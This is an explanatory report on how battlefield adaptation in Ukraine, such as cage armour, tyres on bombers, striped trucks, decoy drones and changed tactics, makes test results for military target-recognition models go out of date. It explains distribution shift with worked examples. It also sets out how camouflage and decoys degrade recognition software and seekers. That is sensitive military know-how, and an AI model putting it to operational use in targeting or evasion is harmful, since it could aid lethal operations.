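# How enemy adaptation makes military AI test results go out of date

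## What does it mean for a military test set to go stale?

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that detects and classifies military objects in sensor data, such as tanks in drone video or trucks in radar images. Most current ATR models learn from labelled examples. Before an army relies on such a model, it tests the model on other labelled examples, which show the enemy's vehicles as they looked when the data was collected. Enemies change their equipment and habits, often quickly in wartime, so the test result may no longer indicate how well the model would perform against them.

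Suppose an army required a model to find at least 85 of every 100 tanks in a set of test images. Last summer the model found 90, and units at the front received it. By winter the enemy covers its tanks with netting, keeps most of them well behind the line, and moves infantry forward in light vehicles that don't appear in the test images. The software hasn't changed. The test result is still accurate for summer conditions, but how well it predicts the model's performance for a drone crew this week depends on why test scores predict performance at all.

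### Why a test score predicts anything

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels on a set of examples, the training set. A model can achieve a close match by memorising those examples, so developers keep other labelled examples, the test set, out of training and measure the model on them. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021), in a guide for US defence evaluators, recommends a three-way split: training data to fit the model, validation data (typically 10–20% of the training data) to choose between versions of the model, and test data that the developer never sees. Evaluators want to know the model's error rate over everything it will meet in use. No fixed sample can give them that, so they use the error rate on the test set as an estimate.

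In target recognition, missing a real target often matters more than other errors. Recall is the share of real targets that the model finds. A model that finds 90 of 100 tanks has a recall of 90%, no matter how many tractors it also reports as tanks.

A held-out score is an unbiased guide to later performance only if the later data come from the same distribution, as Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) point out for language models in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*. "Same distribution" means, roughly, the same kinds of things, looking the same, in the same proportions. If a developer shuffles one collection of images and splits it in two, the halves meet this condition with respect to each other, but shuffling does not make either half resemble next year's images.

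Some standard tests use training and test data that are very similar. MSTAR is a public collection of radar images of military vehicles that ATR researchers have used since the 1990s. For one classification experiment, *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) lists a single serial number for each vehicle type. The T-72 tank is number A64, with 299 training images taken from 17 degrees above the horizontal and 274 test images taken from 15 degrees. A high score on that test means that the model can recognise the same tank from a slightly lower angle. It is weak evidence that the model can recognise another T-72, and weaker still if the crew has welded parts onto it.

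### Census workers and high-school students

The plainest example of the condition failing is a civilian competition in reading handwritten characters, run in 1992 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Census Bureau. According to *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, 1992), entrants received training characters from the forms of 2,100 Census field workers, and later a test disc with characters that 500 high-school students had written in class. *Learning Algorithms for Classification* (LeCun, Jackel and colleagues) reports that many competitors had error rates under 1% on validation samples from the training material, but did "much worse" on the test and were distressed about it. NIST then disclosed that the two sets came from different groups of writers.

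NIST also measured the gap with one simple classifier, always on writers whose digits it had not learned from:

| Classifier learned from | Error on census workers' digits | Error on students' digits |
|---|---|---|
| Census workers | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| Students | 3.5% | 3.8% |

Anyone who had tested only on census workers would have promised 1.7% and delivered 6.8%. Part of that gap exists because the students' digits are harder: even a classifier that learned from students got 3.8% of them wrong. The other three points come from the mismatch. One visible piece of it was the European seven with a bar through the stem, which was far more common among the students. When Kodak added crossed sevens to its training data and changed nothing else, its error on the test digits fell from 4.7% to 4.1%. (The writers may not explain everything. NIST had used different software to cut the characters out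 of the two sets of forms, and the version for the census forms failed on many more characters, perhaps the hardest ones.)

More test data from the same census workers would not have helped. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) gives the usual 95% margin of error for an error rate ν measured on n independent examples as about ±2√(ν(1−ν)/n). For the 1.7% error rate on the roughly 53,000 census digits in NIST's study, that is a tenth of a percentage point, though the true margin is somewhat larger because digits by the same writer resemble each other. The students' error rate differed by five percentage points. The margin accounts for random variation in sampling from one population, but not for a change of population.

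LeCun and colleagues solved their own problem by mixing the two groups of writers into both the training and the test set. This produced MNIST, for decades the standard beginner's benchmark in machine learning. They called such precautions prudent and "usually possible", and here they were possible because the disc already held handwriting from both groups. An army cannot include next winter's vehicles in this summer's test because it does not yet have data on them.

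Test sets can also become less reliable through overuse, as researchers keep picking the methods that happen to do well on them. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed 50,000 MNIST test digits that had been lost since the 1990s, so nobody could have tuned a method to them. A standard network misread 0.82% of the familiar test digits and 1.08% of the recovered ones. Twenty-five years of reuse thus seem to have hidden about a quarter of a percentage point of error, compared with the five points that a new group of writers added for NIST's classifier, though the comparison is rough.

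### Four ways the data can change

Let x be the sensor input, such as an image, and y its correct label. P_t(x, y) is the probability that an object the model meets at time t gives the input x and has the label y. The accuracy of a model f at time t is the probability under P_t that f(x) = y. A test on data from time 0 estimates accuracy under P_0, but someone using the model at a later time t needs to know its accuracy under P_t. The difference between P_0 and P_t is called distribution shift, and data whose distribution keeps changing are called nonstationary. The model's accuracy can therefore change even if f does not.

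The joint probability P_t(x, y) can be factored as P_t(x)·P_t(y|x) or as P_t(y)·P_t(x|y). The usual types of shift hold one factor fixed while another changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the correct label for any given input, P(y|x), does not. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. A military example is a model that was tested on images of tanks in open fields and then encounters a tank under netting at the edge of a wood. The correct label is still "tank", just as the striped trucks that Russia has fielded in Ukraine are still trucks. The model gets it wrong because it was trained on few or no examples that looked like that.

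Label shift is a change in the proportions of the classes, P(y), while the appearance of each class, P(x|y), stays the same. An enemy can cause it by keeping its tanks back and moving more by truck. For example, a model might find 90% of tanks and mistake 5% of trucks for tanks. On a test set of 500 tanks and 500 trucks, it raises 475 tank alarms, of which 450, or about 95%, are correct. If the front then holds 50 tanks and 950 trucks, the model finds 45 tanks and mistakes about 48 trucks for tanks, so slightly more than half its alarms are false. Its recall is still 90%, and its overall accuracy rises from 92.5% to nearly 95% because most of the vehicles are now trucks, which it classifies correctly more often. The old test result would mislead an army that relied on the share of correct alarms, but not one that relied on recall.

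Concept drift is a change in P(y|x), meaning that the same input now needs a different label. According to *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), this can happen where classes are "defined relative to some frame of reference". Friend and enemy are such classes. If one side captures BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicles and uses them in battle, an image it would have correctly labeled "enemy" last month may now need the label "friend". Labels for allegiance, intent or threat are at risk, but labels for vehicle type are largely unaffected because a captured BMP-2 is still a BMP-2.

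In the remaining case, a new class appears. *Dealing with Drift of Adaptation Spaces* (Gheibi and Weyns, 2024) describes this as the probability of a class changing from zero to positive. Suppose the enemy starts bringing up ammunition on small ground robots, and the model has no label for them. It will classify each one as a car, a motorcycle or background. The old test doesn't reveal this failure, because it contains no robots and so can't measure recall for them.

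Researchers use these terms inconsistently. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses "semantic shift" for new classes, and Gheibi and Weyns note that people commonly use "concept drift" for any change in the world that the data reflect. This report uses "concept drift" only in its narrow sense. In practice, changes seldom occur one at a time. The enemy in the opening example netted its tanks (covariate shift), held them back (label shift) and brought in unfamiliar vehicles (a new class) within the same few months. The definitions do not depend on why the data changed, so snow and paint can both cause covariate shift. However, an enemy who alters its vehicles specifically to defeat the model, which is adversarial drift, raises problems that snow does not.

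### The model, the test set and the claim

People say that a model "has gone stale", and the phrase runs together three things that can age separately.

The model is a file of numbers that stays the same over time. It ages only in the sense that its answers fit the current data less well than they fit the old data.

The test set remains a good sample from P_0, but it goes stale when P_0 stops resembling the data the model receives in use. This matters as much for new models as for old ones. If the army retrains its model on winter images and then runs it on last summer's test set, the new model may well score lower than the old one while doing better at the front. An evaluator who trusted the test set would then choose the wrong model to send.

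People also use a test result to make a claim about the model. "The model found 90% of the tanks in images from last June" will always be true, but commanders use an undated version, "The model finds 90% of enemy tanks." Evidence expiry is the point at which the test result no longer supports that undated claim. The idea is familiar in safety engineering. Hodge and colleagues stress that safety claims depend on the setting in which a system is meant to operate, and that its guarantees no longer hold outside that setting. MIT Lincoln Laboratory wants evaluators to tell operators plainly what they assumed, so that people in the field know the conditions under which a model has been tested.

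A model's test score can depend heavily on the data used, even when the enemy has not changed. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) ran a general-purpose image classifier on 289 pictures of military vehicles cut from three public videos from Ukraine. The same model was 81% accurate on the first video, 45% on the second and 88% on the third, a spread that they attributed to video quality. The sample is small and includes no before-and-after comparison, so it cannot show how quickly a test set goes stale. But an evaluator who had only the third video would have reported 88% accuracy, with no sign of the much weaker result on the second.

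A claim about a model's accuracy can go out of date even if the accuracy hasn't fallen. The model may cope with netting, but the summer test is no evidence that it does. Accuracy can even rise. Thomas and colleagues scored two fixed OpenAI language models on material from successive years and found that accuracy fell over time on a task about scientific citations but rose on questions about the news. In both cases, the older a score was, the worse it predicted the next year's. Language models are very different from tank recognition systems, and no enemy was trying to fool these ones. Still, the finding suggests that a stale score is mainly less informative, rather than always too high, as is usually assumed. In war, though, there are good reasons to expect old scores to be too high.

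### How armies test before fielding

Military testing developed around machines for which many of these problems rarely arose. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes the traditional sequence. A programme office first writes a master plan with thresholds, evaluation criteria and decision points. Developmental testing then checks whether the system meets its technical specifications and its contract. In operational testing, typical users try to carry out a mission with the system in conditions as close as possible to those expected in combat. The system is cleared for fielding if it passes and returns to developmental testing if it fails.

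The word "expected" implies a fixed threat. A threshold such as "find 85% of tanks" is meaningless unless planners specify, before the test begins, which tanks, under what cover and among what other traffic. That description then stays the same while the programme continues, often for years. This is tolerable for an aircraft, because its range and handling do not depend on how the enemy has recently painted its vehicles, and where enemy weapons do matter, new ones have usually taken years to arrive. No part of a recognition model's performance is independent of the enemy in this way, because the enemy's appearance is the model's input.

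The National Academies committee concluded that the testing process that had served most Air Force weapons well for 70 years was not designed for AI and fails when applied to it. The committee called it "a certainty" that deployed models will meet conditions absent from their training data, and it wanted testing to continue after fielding. Lincoln Laboratory had already advised evaluators to revise the test set whenever their understanding of the threat changes. The traditional process lets a system that fails its test return to an earlier stage, but it has no obvious step for a system that passed before the enemy changed.

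## What have the two sides in Ukraine changed about vehicles, tactics and forces?

Since 2022, both armies in Ukraine have kept changing what the other side's sensors detect, though few of the changes were first made to fool software. Crews bolted extra protection against explosives onto their vehicles. Commanders held tanks back because drones kept destroying them, and Russia flew its attack drones higher, out of machine-gun range. All of these changes give a recognition model unfamiliar data, whatever the reason for them.

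### Logs, cages and shells

Early in the war, Russian truck crews in rear areas stacked logs around their vehicles as makeshift armour. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) shows one such truck in 2023 and lists nets, arrays of spikes, "cope cages" and "turtle tanks" as later measures. A cope cage is a frame of bars or mesh mounted away from the armour so that a drone hits the frame first. A turtle tank has a shell of metal sheeting over most of its body. Both sides use such additions, and Ukraine has put elaborate cages on its American-made Abrams tanks.

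These changes would have made sense even if the other side had no AI systems. A cage protects against a drone flown by a human pilot just as well as against one with recognition software. But a shell that covers the turret also hides many of the features that make a tank recognizable from above, so the crew unintentionally causes a covariate shift.

Crews will keep cage armour on their vehicles as long as drones threaten them, whether or not anyone's software can recognise a caged vehicle, so evaluators have time to collect pictures and add them to a test set. But much of this armour is improvised, and Newdick describes the cages as increasingly complicated, so a test set with plenty of caged tanks from one year may still be a poor guide to the next year's cages.

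### Tyres on the bombers

In late August 2023 satellite images showed coverings on Russian strategic bombers at Engels-2, an airbase roughly 300 miles from the Ukrainian border, and sharper images revealed that they were car or truck tyres. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* counted at least five Tu-95MS and three Tu-160 bombers with tyres around the upper fuselage, and some of the Tu-95s also had them along the wings. By 6 September a Su-34 strike aircraft near Voronezh, about 100 miles from the border, apparently had tyres too, according to The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires*. The practice was still in use in October 2024, when DroneXL (2024) reported up to 20 tyres on each wing of Tu-95MS bombers at Olenya, inside the Arctic Circle.

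The War Zone linked the tyres to a new Ukrainian missile because of when they appeared. Ukraine had just disclosed a version of its Neptune anti-ship missile that could strike targets on land, and had first used it on 23 August against an air defence system in Crimea. Crude drones had attacked Engels-2 repeatedly before then, but no tyres had appeared. A Ukrainian official told the outlet that the missile flies to a set location by satellite navigation, then uses an infrared camera to look for a match with a stored picture of the target. Missiles of this type generally abort the attack if they find no match.

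That is suggestive but circumstantial. The new Neptune had a claimed range of about 400 kilometres, too short to reach Engels-2 without modification, and Ukraine's allies did not let it fire their own image-matching missiles into Russia. So if The War Zone is right, Russia was preparing for a weapon that could not yet hit the base. Others thought the tyres might simply give some physical protection. Ground crews had to take the tyres off before each flight and put them back afterwards, and a stack of rubber on a fuelled aircraft is a fire hazard. Russian commanders evidently thought them worth the trouble for more than a year, but that does not show whether the tyres worked.

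A seeker that compares the scene with a stored picture is simpler than a model that has learned from thousands of labelled examples. At a think-tank discussion on 13 September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on a plane's wings cause problems for learned models too. Moore called this a "classic unclassified example" and said that "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane" (transcript, CSIS, *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, 2024). Moore then imagined an army that takes six months to adjust its model, only for the enemy to put something else on the wings the next day and break the model again.

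The same day, The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) reported the remark as the US military's confirmation of Russia's purpose. The transcript doesn't fully support that reading, because in the passage on tyres Moore spoke of "the adversary" without naming Russia. Moore also gave no figures. Moore's command was running its own trials of computer-vision models, so the remark is decent evidence that tyres interfere with such models, but weak evidence about what anyone at Engels-2 intended.

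Two other Russian measures fit the image-matching explanation. Warships of Russia's Black Sea Fleet appeared with large parts of their hulls blacked out around the time Ukraine began using the British-made Storm Shadow missile, which also homes in by matching images. The black paint disguises a ship by breaking up its outline. At Engels-2, someone painted the outlines of Tu-95 bombers on the tarmac next to the real ones, which makes bare concrete look like a target.

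### The striped trucks

The change most clearly aimed at machine-learning recognition software came in the last days of May 2026. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, relayed a 30 May report of a Russian KamAZ truck with black-and-white stripes. On 31 May a picture of a zebra-striped KamAZ circulated on Telegram, where a Russian military blogger described the paint as "an attempt to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones". By 1 June Newdick had several images of KamAZ and Ural heavy trucks and could make out two patterns, one of broad, roughly straight stripes and the other a swirling, leaf-like design. Both covered most of the truck's exterior, including the wheels and tyres.

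The trucks had become worth disguising because Ukraine had changed its targets. RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, describes a "middle strike" campaign against Russian supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. One of the weapons is the Hornet, a US-made polystyrene drone that Ukraine has flown since spring 2026 and that reportedly costs $6,000. The operator reportedly picks an object, which AI may have flagged first, and the drone then dives on it. Because the search is partly automated, one person could watch several drones at once. That person might then miss a truck the software fails to flag, even if they would have recognised it immediately when watching a single screen.

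Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, explained to RFE/RL how paint could have this effect. A recognition model learns to associate colours, textures and patterns with labels. For Russian vehicles, the obvious features include forest green and the letter Z. Developers also have to keep the model narrow so that, in De Cubber's example, one that learns to recognise military buses doesn't apply the same label to school buses. They therefore can't simply make the model more tolerant of odd-looking vehicles, especially where army trucks share roads with civilian traffic.

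Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes the vehicles "out of distribution", meaning they no longer look like the images the classifier learned from. He expected any one paint scheme to work only briefly. The other side would retrain its classifier on thousands of images of painted trucks, the painters would change the pattern, and the cycle would start again. Asked about the trucks, a spokesperson for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence innovation programme, said the Russians were "continuously testing new camouflage, and we are continuously adapting too", but would not discuss specifics.

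Different Russian units probably painted their trucks differently from the start. RFE/RL suggested that the swirling pattern might be the next step in this cycle, but the dates make that unlikely. Newdick had pictures of both designs within two days of the first report, which left no time for Ukraine to retrain a model and for Russia to notice. An evaluator who had rushed to add the zebra trucks to a test set would still have had no swirls in it, even though the two patterns were in use at about the same time.

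Nobody has published a test of whether the paint works, such as a comparison of a model's recall on striped and plain trucks of the same type, and there are several reasons to doubt that it does.

One weakness of the stripes is that they may not hide a truck's heat. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), which reprints a France 24 report, quotes the researcher Branka Marijan on the thermal cameras that Ukrainian drones reportedly carry alongside ordinary ones. Stripes would offer very little protection against these cameras, which detect the warmth of engines and bodies. Newdick makes the same point, especially for longer infrared wavelengths. But Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, notes that some paint might itself reduce a truck's heat signature.

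Human operators also limit the paint's usefulness, because a person can easily spot a zebra-striped lorry on a Ukrainian road. Brave1's spokesperson told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike. Humphreys's own group at the Radionavigation Laboratory wrote in July, in *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), that remote operators still fly the drones, though it expected AI to take on more of the work. Newdick concludes that the paint is useful only where no human is likely to look, and that it was probably meant for the search phase, before an operator is involved.

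The stripes could also make vehicles easier to identify. Nothing else on the battlefield looks like them, so a model that had learned the pattern could classify any vehicle with it as hostile. Marijan also sees a risk that a model trained too heavily on stripes might flag a logo on a civilian van or a design on a building. One of the Russian bloggers thought the paint was unlikely to affect modern algorithms, but said that only combat would show whether it did.

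So the paint may have lowered recall a lot, a little or not at all. A quick new test would not have settled it, because a new disguise is rare in the data when evaluators most need to measure its effect. Suppose that in the first week an army had gathered 30 independent pictures of striped trucks, and its model found the truck in 24 of them. The measured recall would be 80%, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, using the same formula as for the census digits. If some of the pictures showed the same truck, the margin would be wider.

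### Decoys

Russia's long-range attack drones are mostly versions of the Iranian-designed Shahed, which Russia builds under the name Geran. Russia flies them alongside decoys, mainly the Gerbera. *Russian Drone Warfare* (Black, 2025) describes the Gerbera as a drone made of cheap materials that resembles the Geran-2. Its main purpose is to make Ukraine waste interceptors and ammunition. The decoys target the whole air defence system, including tired radar operators, and would work even if the system used no AI.

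Decoy use is also the change with the best figures tied to specific dates, because Ukrainian official sources have published roughly how many of the total drones are strike drones since 8 September 2025. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) compiles the figures for the last quarter of 2025, and the Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026) gives a comparable figure for February.

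| Period | Drones launched | Share that were strike drones |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 5,298 | 58% |
| November 2025 | 5,447 | 62% |
| December 2025 | 5,131 | 60% |
| February 2026 | 5,059 | about 63% |
| Night of 5–6 December 2025 | 653 | 46% |
| Night of 13–14 December 2025 | 138 | 62% |
| Night of 22–23 December 2025 | 635 | 63% |

One feature of the war that barely changed is the monthly share of decoys among the drones Russia launches. Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones* reports that in October 2025 the Ukrainian Air Force's spokesman put the split at about 60% Shaheds and 40% decoys. An analyst's estimate for May 2026, in Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026), was still 30–40% decoys. Anokhin also lists strike drones for January to August 2025, but each figure is 59% of that month's launches, so the figures can't show a trend.

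The mix of strike drones and decoys varies much more from night to night. Anokhin finds that the share of strike drones tends to fall in mass attacks and can reach 80% in small, targeted ones. This matters for a hypothetical classifier that recognises 90% of strike drones and mistakes 20% of decoys for them. With the usual mix of 60% strike drones and 40% decoys, about 87% of its strike-drone alarms would be correct. That figure falls to 79% with the mix of 5–6 December and rises to 95% in a small raid with 80% strike drones. This change in the mix is called label shift, and it happens in both directions within a week. A test that uses the monthly average mix would give the right figure for the month as a whole, but would tend to overstate the share of correct alarms in mass attacks, when the defence is under most strain.

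The calculation assumes that the sensor can tell the two drones apart at least some of the time. The problem is worse if a Gerbera and a Geran-2 look identical to the sensor, because an input that once indicated a strike drone now comes from one only about 60% of the time. This is concept drift, and retraining on that sensor's data will not separate the two classes. Whether decoys cause label shift or concept drift therefore depends on the sensor as much as on the decoy. The War Zone's piece on tyres quotes General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, as saying in August 2024 that an inflatable F-35 will no longer fool anybody by itself, and that a decoy has to copy the aircraft's signature and pattern of activity.

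The labels are slightly imprecise, because some decoys carry small explosive charges and some carry cameras for reconnaissance. An air defence crew sorting drones by how dangerous they are would label an armed Gerbera differently from an empty one, even though they are the same type of drone.

Ukraine uses decoys too, and in 2024 The War Zone judged that it had so far made more use of physical decoys than Russia had. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general who visited Ukraine in October 2025, reports in CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* that Ukraine has invested in decoys and deception and builds its headquarters deep underground. There are no public counts of Ukrainian decoys comparable to those for the Gerbera. Russia does have recognition software that decoys could deceive. The newest Geran drones have cameras for selecting targets, and they can follow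 a target by themselves if the link to the operator fails in the last part of the flight.

### Higher, faster and in a different mix

By May 2025 Russia had begun to launch Shahed-type drones in swarms, send radar decoys with them and fly them higher, according to an analysis by the Ukrainian data-journalism outlet Texty that Euromaidan Press (2025) reported. Ryan says the drones fly higher because that makes them harder to hit with the heavy machine guns on mobile vehicles that Ukraine uses against many of them. The drones also fly more variable routes.

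The extra height makes a drone look smaller to a camera on the ground. At twice the distance, its image is half as wide and half as tall, so it covers a quarter as many pixels. It may also now appear against cloud instead of a treeline. A model that did well on low-flying Shaheds has to recognise the same object from much less information. This is covariate shift again, although Russia did not change the drone's physical appearance.

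Russia then changed the drones. The Geran-3 and its successors have jet engines instead of a piston engine and propeller, so they also sound different. Welsch (2026), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX*, puts the Geran-4 at roughly three times the speed of the Geran-2 and says it can fly much higher. Observers first saw the Geran-4 in the summer of 2025, and series production began in January 2026. Rozouvan (2026), in *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages*, reports a statement by the Ukrainian Air Force's spokesman on 14 August 2026 that jet-powered types made up as many as two-thirds of the attack drones in some strikes, though propeller types were still more numerous overall. In early August, almost all the drones used in attacks on the Odesa region were Geran-4s. Meanwhile, Russia appeared to be moving its older Geran-2s to targets nearer the front line.

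A test set that matched the national proportions would therefore have had the wrong mix for both Odesa and the Donbas. A jet drone is also a new class for any model whose labels cover only propeller types. So is the Banderol, which Welsch calls a hybrid missile-drone, half drone and half cruise missile. It is not obvious which old label an evaluator should count as correct for the Banderol.

The overall mix of weapons can shift within a month. Welsch's counts of Russian long-range weapons fired at civilian targets in the summer of 2026 were:

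| | June 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range drones | 5,744 | 4,861 |
| Cruise missiles | 82 | 253 |
| Ballistic missiles | 94 | 123 |
| Missiles as a share of the total | 3.0% | 7.2% |

Russia launched 15% fewer drones and three times as many cruise missiles. Welsch's explanations concern Ukraine's shortage of interceptors, Russia's production lines and pressure on Ukrainian morale and exports, and none of them involves recognition software. But the change was still a label shift for a model that sorts radar tracks or images into drones and missiles, because the proportion of missiles more than doubled.

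### Fewer tanks, more motorcycles and men on foot

Drones watching a Russian ground attack no longer typically see a column of armoured vehicles. The Economist's *Ukraine is now struggling to cling on, not to win*, drawing on Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute, describes Russian forces advancing slowly in small units, often on motorcycles "because tanks are too easy to spot". The Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank that tracks the fighting daily, reports motorcycle raids in the direction of Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, in the winter of 2024–25. By October 2025, Ryan found, Russian infantry was attacking in teams of two to four, and sometimes as single soldiers under thermal blankets. Moving vehicles within 15 kilometres of the front was difficult or impossible, and infantry walked 10 to 15 kilometres to their positions.

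The evidence on how far ground tactics have shifted is indirect. There is no equivalent of the Air Force's drone counts for ground forces, and nobody seems to have published the share of assaults that use tanks, motorcycles or only men on foot. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) notes that open-source trackers recorded falling Russian tank losses through 2025, and in April of that year a senior Finnish military official said that Russia was sending "almost none" of its newly built tanks to the front and was storing them for later. Fewer losses could also mean that the tanks that do fight are better protected, but the Finnish statement and Ryan's interviews make it more likely that fewer tanks went forward. It is fairly certain that tank use fell, but not by how much.

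A shift like this can greatly change a model's overall score. In the previous example of label shift, recall held steady because it was measured for tanks alone. Armies may also quote a single recall figure for all targets, which depends on the mix. Suppose a model finds 90% of vehicles and 50% of soldiers on foot. It finds 82 of the 100 targets in a test set of 80 vehicles and 20 soldiers, but only 58 when there are 20 vehicles and 80 soldiers. Overall recall drops by 24 percentage points even though the model is no worse at finding either kind of target. The thermal blankets lower recall further by making each soldier harder to see.

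If the tanks in storage return for a later offensive, the mix of vehicles could change back just as quickly. An army that had dropped tanks from its test set because they were rare would then have no recent test results for them.

Ukrainian servicemen told the Institute for the Study of War that cloud and rain limited their drone flights in October and November 2025, and that Russian troops used those days to infiltrate in larger groups. A test set built from drone video will mostly show what the enemy does on clear days, so it would underrepresent the larger infantry groups near Pokrovsk.

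The user's own decisions can also change the mix of vehicles. When Ukraine sent drones to hunt supply trucks far behind the lines, any recognition software on board had to work on roads full of civilian vehicles instead of at a front with almost none. Russia had not yet changed anything, and only introduced the striped paint later.

### Which changes were aimed at software?

The table sorts the changes by their likely purpose and by the kind of shift they cause. Several entries depend on the sensor or on the model's list of labels.

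| Change | Dated evidence | Likely purpose | Type of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs on Russian trucks | Photograph from 2023 | Stop fragments and projectiles | Covariate shift |
| Cages, shells, nets and spikes (both sides) | After the logs, still developing in 2026 | Stop drones from reaching the armour | Covariate shift |
| Darkened hulls on Russian warships | 2023 | Probably to defeat image matching | Covariate shift |
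| Tyres on Russian aircraft | From late August 2023 | Probably to defeat image matching | Covariate shift |
| Painted outlines of aircraft | Reported September 2024 | Probably to attract image-matching missiles | New class, or concept drift if the sensor can't tell them from aircraft |
| Ukrainian ground decoys | Reported 2024 and 2025 | Draw fire from any attacker | As for painted outlines |
| Gerbera decoys | About 40% of launches from autumn 2025 | Exhaust air defences | New class at first, then label shift; concept drift if the sensor can't tell them apart |
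| Higher flight paths | By May 2025 | Escape gunfire | Covariate shift |
| Jet-powered drones | Up to two-thirds of some strikes, August 2026 | Outrun interceptors | New class, then label shift |
| More missiles, fewer drones | June to July 2026 | Exploit the shortage of interceptors | Label shift |
| Motorcycles and small infantry groups instead of armour | From winter 2024–25 | Survive under constant drone surveillance | Label shift; new class if the model has no label for motorcycles |
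| Thermal blankets | Reported October 2025 | Hide from thermal cameras, whoever is watching | Covariate shift |
| Striped trucks | From 30 May 2026 | Confuse recognition software | Covariate shift |

Only the stripes are plainly a response to learned recognition models, and even there the evidence of intent comes from Russian bloggers and outside experts, not from the Russian army. The tyres, hulls and outlines were probably meant to counter older, simpler automatic seekers. Guns, warheads, interceptors or human observers are enough to explain all the other changes. An intelligence officer who watched only for tricks against AI would have noticed the striped trucks but missed most of the changes that could make a test set out of date.

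## What happens to recognition when radio and sound signatures change?

Recognition is harder for receivers that detect radars, drone radios or engines than for cameras, because the enemy can alter the signal or stop sending it, while even a tank under netting still reflects light. Armies have dealt with this problem since the Second World War, so electronic warfare, the contest over radar, radio and jamming, has the longest record of keeping recognition up to date.

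### Matching a signal to a library

*Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023), a RAND study for the US Air Force, describes how an aircraft's warning receiver identifies enemy radars. The receiver scans the radio bands for bursts of power and measures features such as the average frequency, the number of pulses per second and the length of each pulse. It then compares these values with a library of known radars that analysts have compiled from earlier encounters. A clear match identifies the radar. Signals with a partial match or none go to analysts for further study.

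Suppose a library has two entries, with invented numbers:

| Entry | Frequency (MHz) | Pulses per second | Pulse length (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search radar | 2,900–3,000 | 300–400 | 5–7 |
| Missile-guidance radar | 3,100–3,200 | 1,500–2,000 | 0.5–1 |

A signal at 2,950 MHz with 350 six-microsecond pulses per second matches the search radar. If that radar gains a mode at 3,050 MHz, signals in the new mode match neither entry, and the receiver can only report an unknown emitter. If the guidance radar instead gains a mode that falls inside the search radar's ranges, the receiver misidentifies it as the search radar, and the pilot thinks the enemy is only searching when it may be about to fire. Misidentification is the more dangerous error, partly because a clear match gives analysts no reason to look again.

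The 3,050 MHz mode is a covariate shift, since the radar is the same and only its signal has changed. The overlapping mode is concept drift, because a signal that used to mean "search radar" may now mean "guidance radar". Repeating the old test would reveal neither change. Suppose the receiver identified 98% of recorded guidance-radar signals, and the radar now spends half its time in a mode that the receiver always gets wrong. Recall would still be 98% on the recordings, but 49% in use.

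Hardware used to keep such changes rare. Chain Home, the British network that became the first operational military radar in 1938, sent 25 pulses a second because engineers had wired it that way. Vedula and colleagues write that for decades afterwards, radar signals carried the fingerprints of the equipment that made them, and most changed slowly. Software-defined radars can now generate signals that nobody has recorded before and switch rapidly between them. The RAND team calls matching signals against a library "a memory game", even though modern receivers may record hundreds of features instead of a handful.

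### The submarine receiver that went quiet

In 1942 German submarines began to carry Metox, a receiver that warned the crew when an Allied aircraft was searching for them with radar. It detected the wavelengths of about 1.5 metres that the aircraft then used, often giving the boat time to dive. In early 1943 Allied aircraft began to use a new radar with a wavelength of about 10 centimetres. Metox could not detect it, so crews got no warning from the receiver.

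German engineers had recovered a 10-centimetre radar set from a British bomber that crashed near Rotterdam in February 1943, but the navy did not get a suitable receiver, Naxos, to sea until the autumn. Meanwhile, German investigators began to suspect that radiation from Metox was leading aircraft to the boats. Metox still worked as well as ever against the older radar, and a bench test would have confirmed this, but crews mistakenly treated its silence as evidence that no aircraft was searching for them.

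### Changing frequencies in Ukraine

At the start of the war in Ukraine, most small drones had a radio link to their pilot, which the other side could detect and jam. In the war's second year, the Royal United Services Institute estimated that Russia had at least one major electronic warfare system for every 10 kilometres of front, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian drone losses "at 10,000 a month"*. Drone makers responded with radios that change frequency. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes the Vector, a German reconnaissance drone whose data link scans for interference and switches frequency when jammed.

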